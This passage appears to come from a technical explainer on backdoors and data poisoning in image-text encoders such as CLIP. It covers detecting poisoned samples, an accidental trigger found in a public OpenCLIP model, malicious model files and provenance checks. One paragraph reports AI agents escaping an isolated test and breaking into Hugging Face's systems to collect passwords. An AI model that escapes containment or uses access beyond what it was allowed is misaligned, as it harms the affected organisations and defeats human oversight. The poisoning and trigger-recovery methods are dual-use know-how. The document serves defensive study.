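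Hashes also can't help if an image was already poisoned when the publisher added it to the list. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* reports that after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, artists on the site ArtStation uploaded images that read "NoAI" as a protest. They were openly trying to taint future training data, though not to plant a backdoor.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison datasets. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they searched for domains that had changed both owner and images. Only one domain hosting more than ten images matched, and its new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, up to 183 million images had changed, which was too many to check by hand. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. They detected changed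 images by comparing CLIP features, so they could have missed an attacker who kept the original picture and added a faint trigger.

### An accidental backdoor in a public model

Poisoned training images can also be detected by their position in feature space. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* describes a search that trains CLIP on the suspicious data, then measures how isolated each image is within a random batch. Triggered images have similar features and lie far from clean ones. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a poisoned image in a batch of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of being the only poisoned one, so its nearest neighbours are usually distant clean images.

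One of the scores for image q is

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where NN_k(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbours and d_k is the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 0.6 for q and 0.2 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3. An image in an evenly filled region scores about 1. A second version, DAO, raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data occupy nearby.

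With a ResNet-50, both scores ranked a poisoned image above a clean one at least 97% of the time for every attack tested. They were less reliable with a Vision Transformer. Once the model was trained, searching Conceptual Captions 3M took 15 minutes on four GPUs.

The researchers also ran the search on the original dataset, without adding any poison. They ranked the images by DAO score and inspected the top ones by hand. Many were placeholders for images that were no longer available. Others were similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These appeared 798 times, more than the 300 poisoned pairs that Carlini and Terzis had used in a dataset of about the same size.

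To check whether models had learned this as a backdoor, the researchers adapted Neural Cleanse to search for a trigger that leads to the cake caption. The recovered pattern succeeded on 92.4% of ImageNet test photos with their own CLIP model and on 98.9% with a ResNet-50 model that the OpenCLIP project had released publicly.

These success rates don't prove that the repeated cakes caused the effect, because optimised patches can also fool clean encoders, as AdvEncoder's did. Recovering patterns of the same size for ordinary captions would provide a baseline. The link to the public model is also less direct, because it was trained on the larger Conceptual 12M, while the count of 798 comes from the 3M set. The better evidence is that the researchers first found the cakes through their unusual features, then recovered a recognisable cake pattern from both models.

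### Released models and malicious files

The OpenCLIP model, a public encoder, appears to have a backdoor, but nothing suggests that anyone planted it. Confirming that a backdoor was deliberate would require a working trigger and evidence of where the backdoor came from, such as poisoned training files or a comparison with the original weights.

Security researchers have documented malicious code in model files on model hubs, which is a different problem from backdoored weights. Some file formats, notably Python's pickle, can run a program when a user loads the model, and that program can steal passwords without affecting any prediction. Safer formats such as safetensors prevent this by storing only numbers and descriptions of them, but a model saved in them can still have a backdoor, because the backdoor behaviour comes from ordinary weights.

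The break-in at Hugging Face, the largest hub for open models, began with malicious code in a dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the dataset exploited two flaws in the company's processing system, which let the intruder run code and then collect passwords for other systems. The intruder was a group of AI agents, which OpenAI's technical report on the incident identifies as OpenAI models that had escaped from an isolated test while trying to solve cybersecurity problems. According to Fortune (2026), the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

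Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents that broke into its internal systems had tampered with public models or datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company's later investigation also found no unauthorised commits or package releases, and no database changes from the machines it examined. The article notes that these findings don't rule out that the agents had the access needed to make changes. The incident is therefore evidence that a hub's internal systems can be broken into, but not that anyone has used such access to replace an encoder.

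Users can protect themselves against a replaced file by checking where it came from. Hugging Face keeps models in Git repositories, so users can pin a download to a specific version, and publishers can sign their changes with a cryptographic key. A hash protects users most when they get it from somewhere other than the hub, since an intruder who can replace a model may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it. None of these checks would flag the OpenCLIP model, because its publisher meant to release that file.

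A high download count is a poor substitute for such checks. For *Customization under Fire* (2026), researchers uploaded harmless LoRA add-ons for image generators and easily raised a download count by more than 100. They also uploaded poisoned add-ons to the hub Civitai to test its defences, but kept them private so that nobody else would use them.

### What an absence of known cases can show

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. This is some evidence against frequent, careless attacks, which would probably have left traces such as repurchased domains full of strange images. It is much weaker evidence against careful attacks, because a victim may mistake the effect of a trigger for an ordinary error, and outsiders often can't inspect the training data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers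 of image generators have become cautious about disclosing their training data.

Scanning more released models would help only as far as the scanner works. If a share p of models have backdoors and the scanner catches a share d of those, the chance that n randomly chosen models all pass is

$$(1-pd)^n$$

With a perfect scanner, 300 clean results would make it unlikely (a chance of about 5% or less) that more than 1% of models have backdoors. If the scanner catches only one backdoor in five, the same results rule out only backdoor rates above about 5%. If it can't detect a certain kind of backdoor, as DECREE failed to detect Poison-then-Hide backdoors, clean results don't show how common that kind is. A random sample also reveals little about the few encoders that most applications share.
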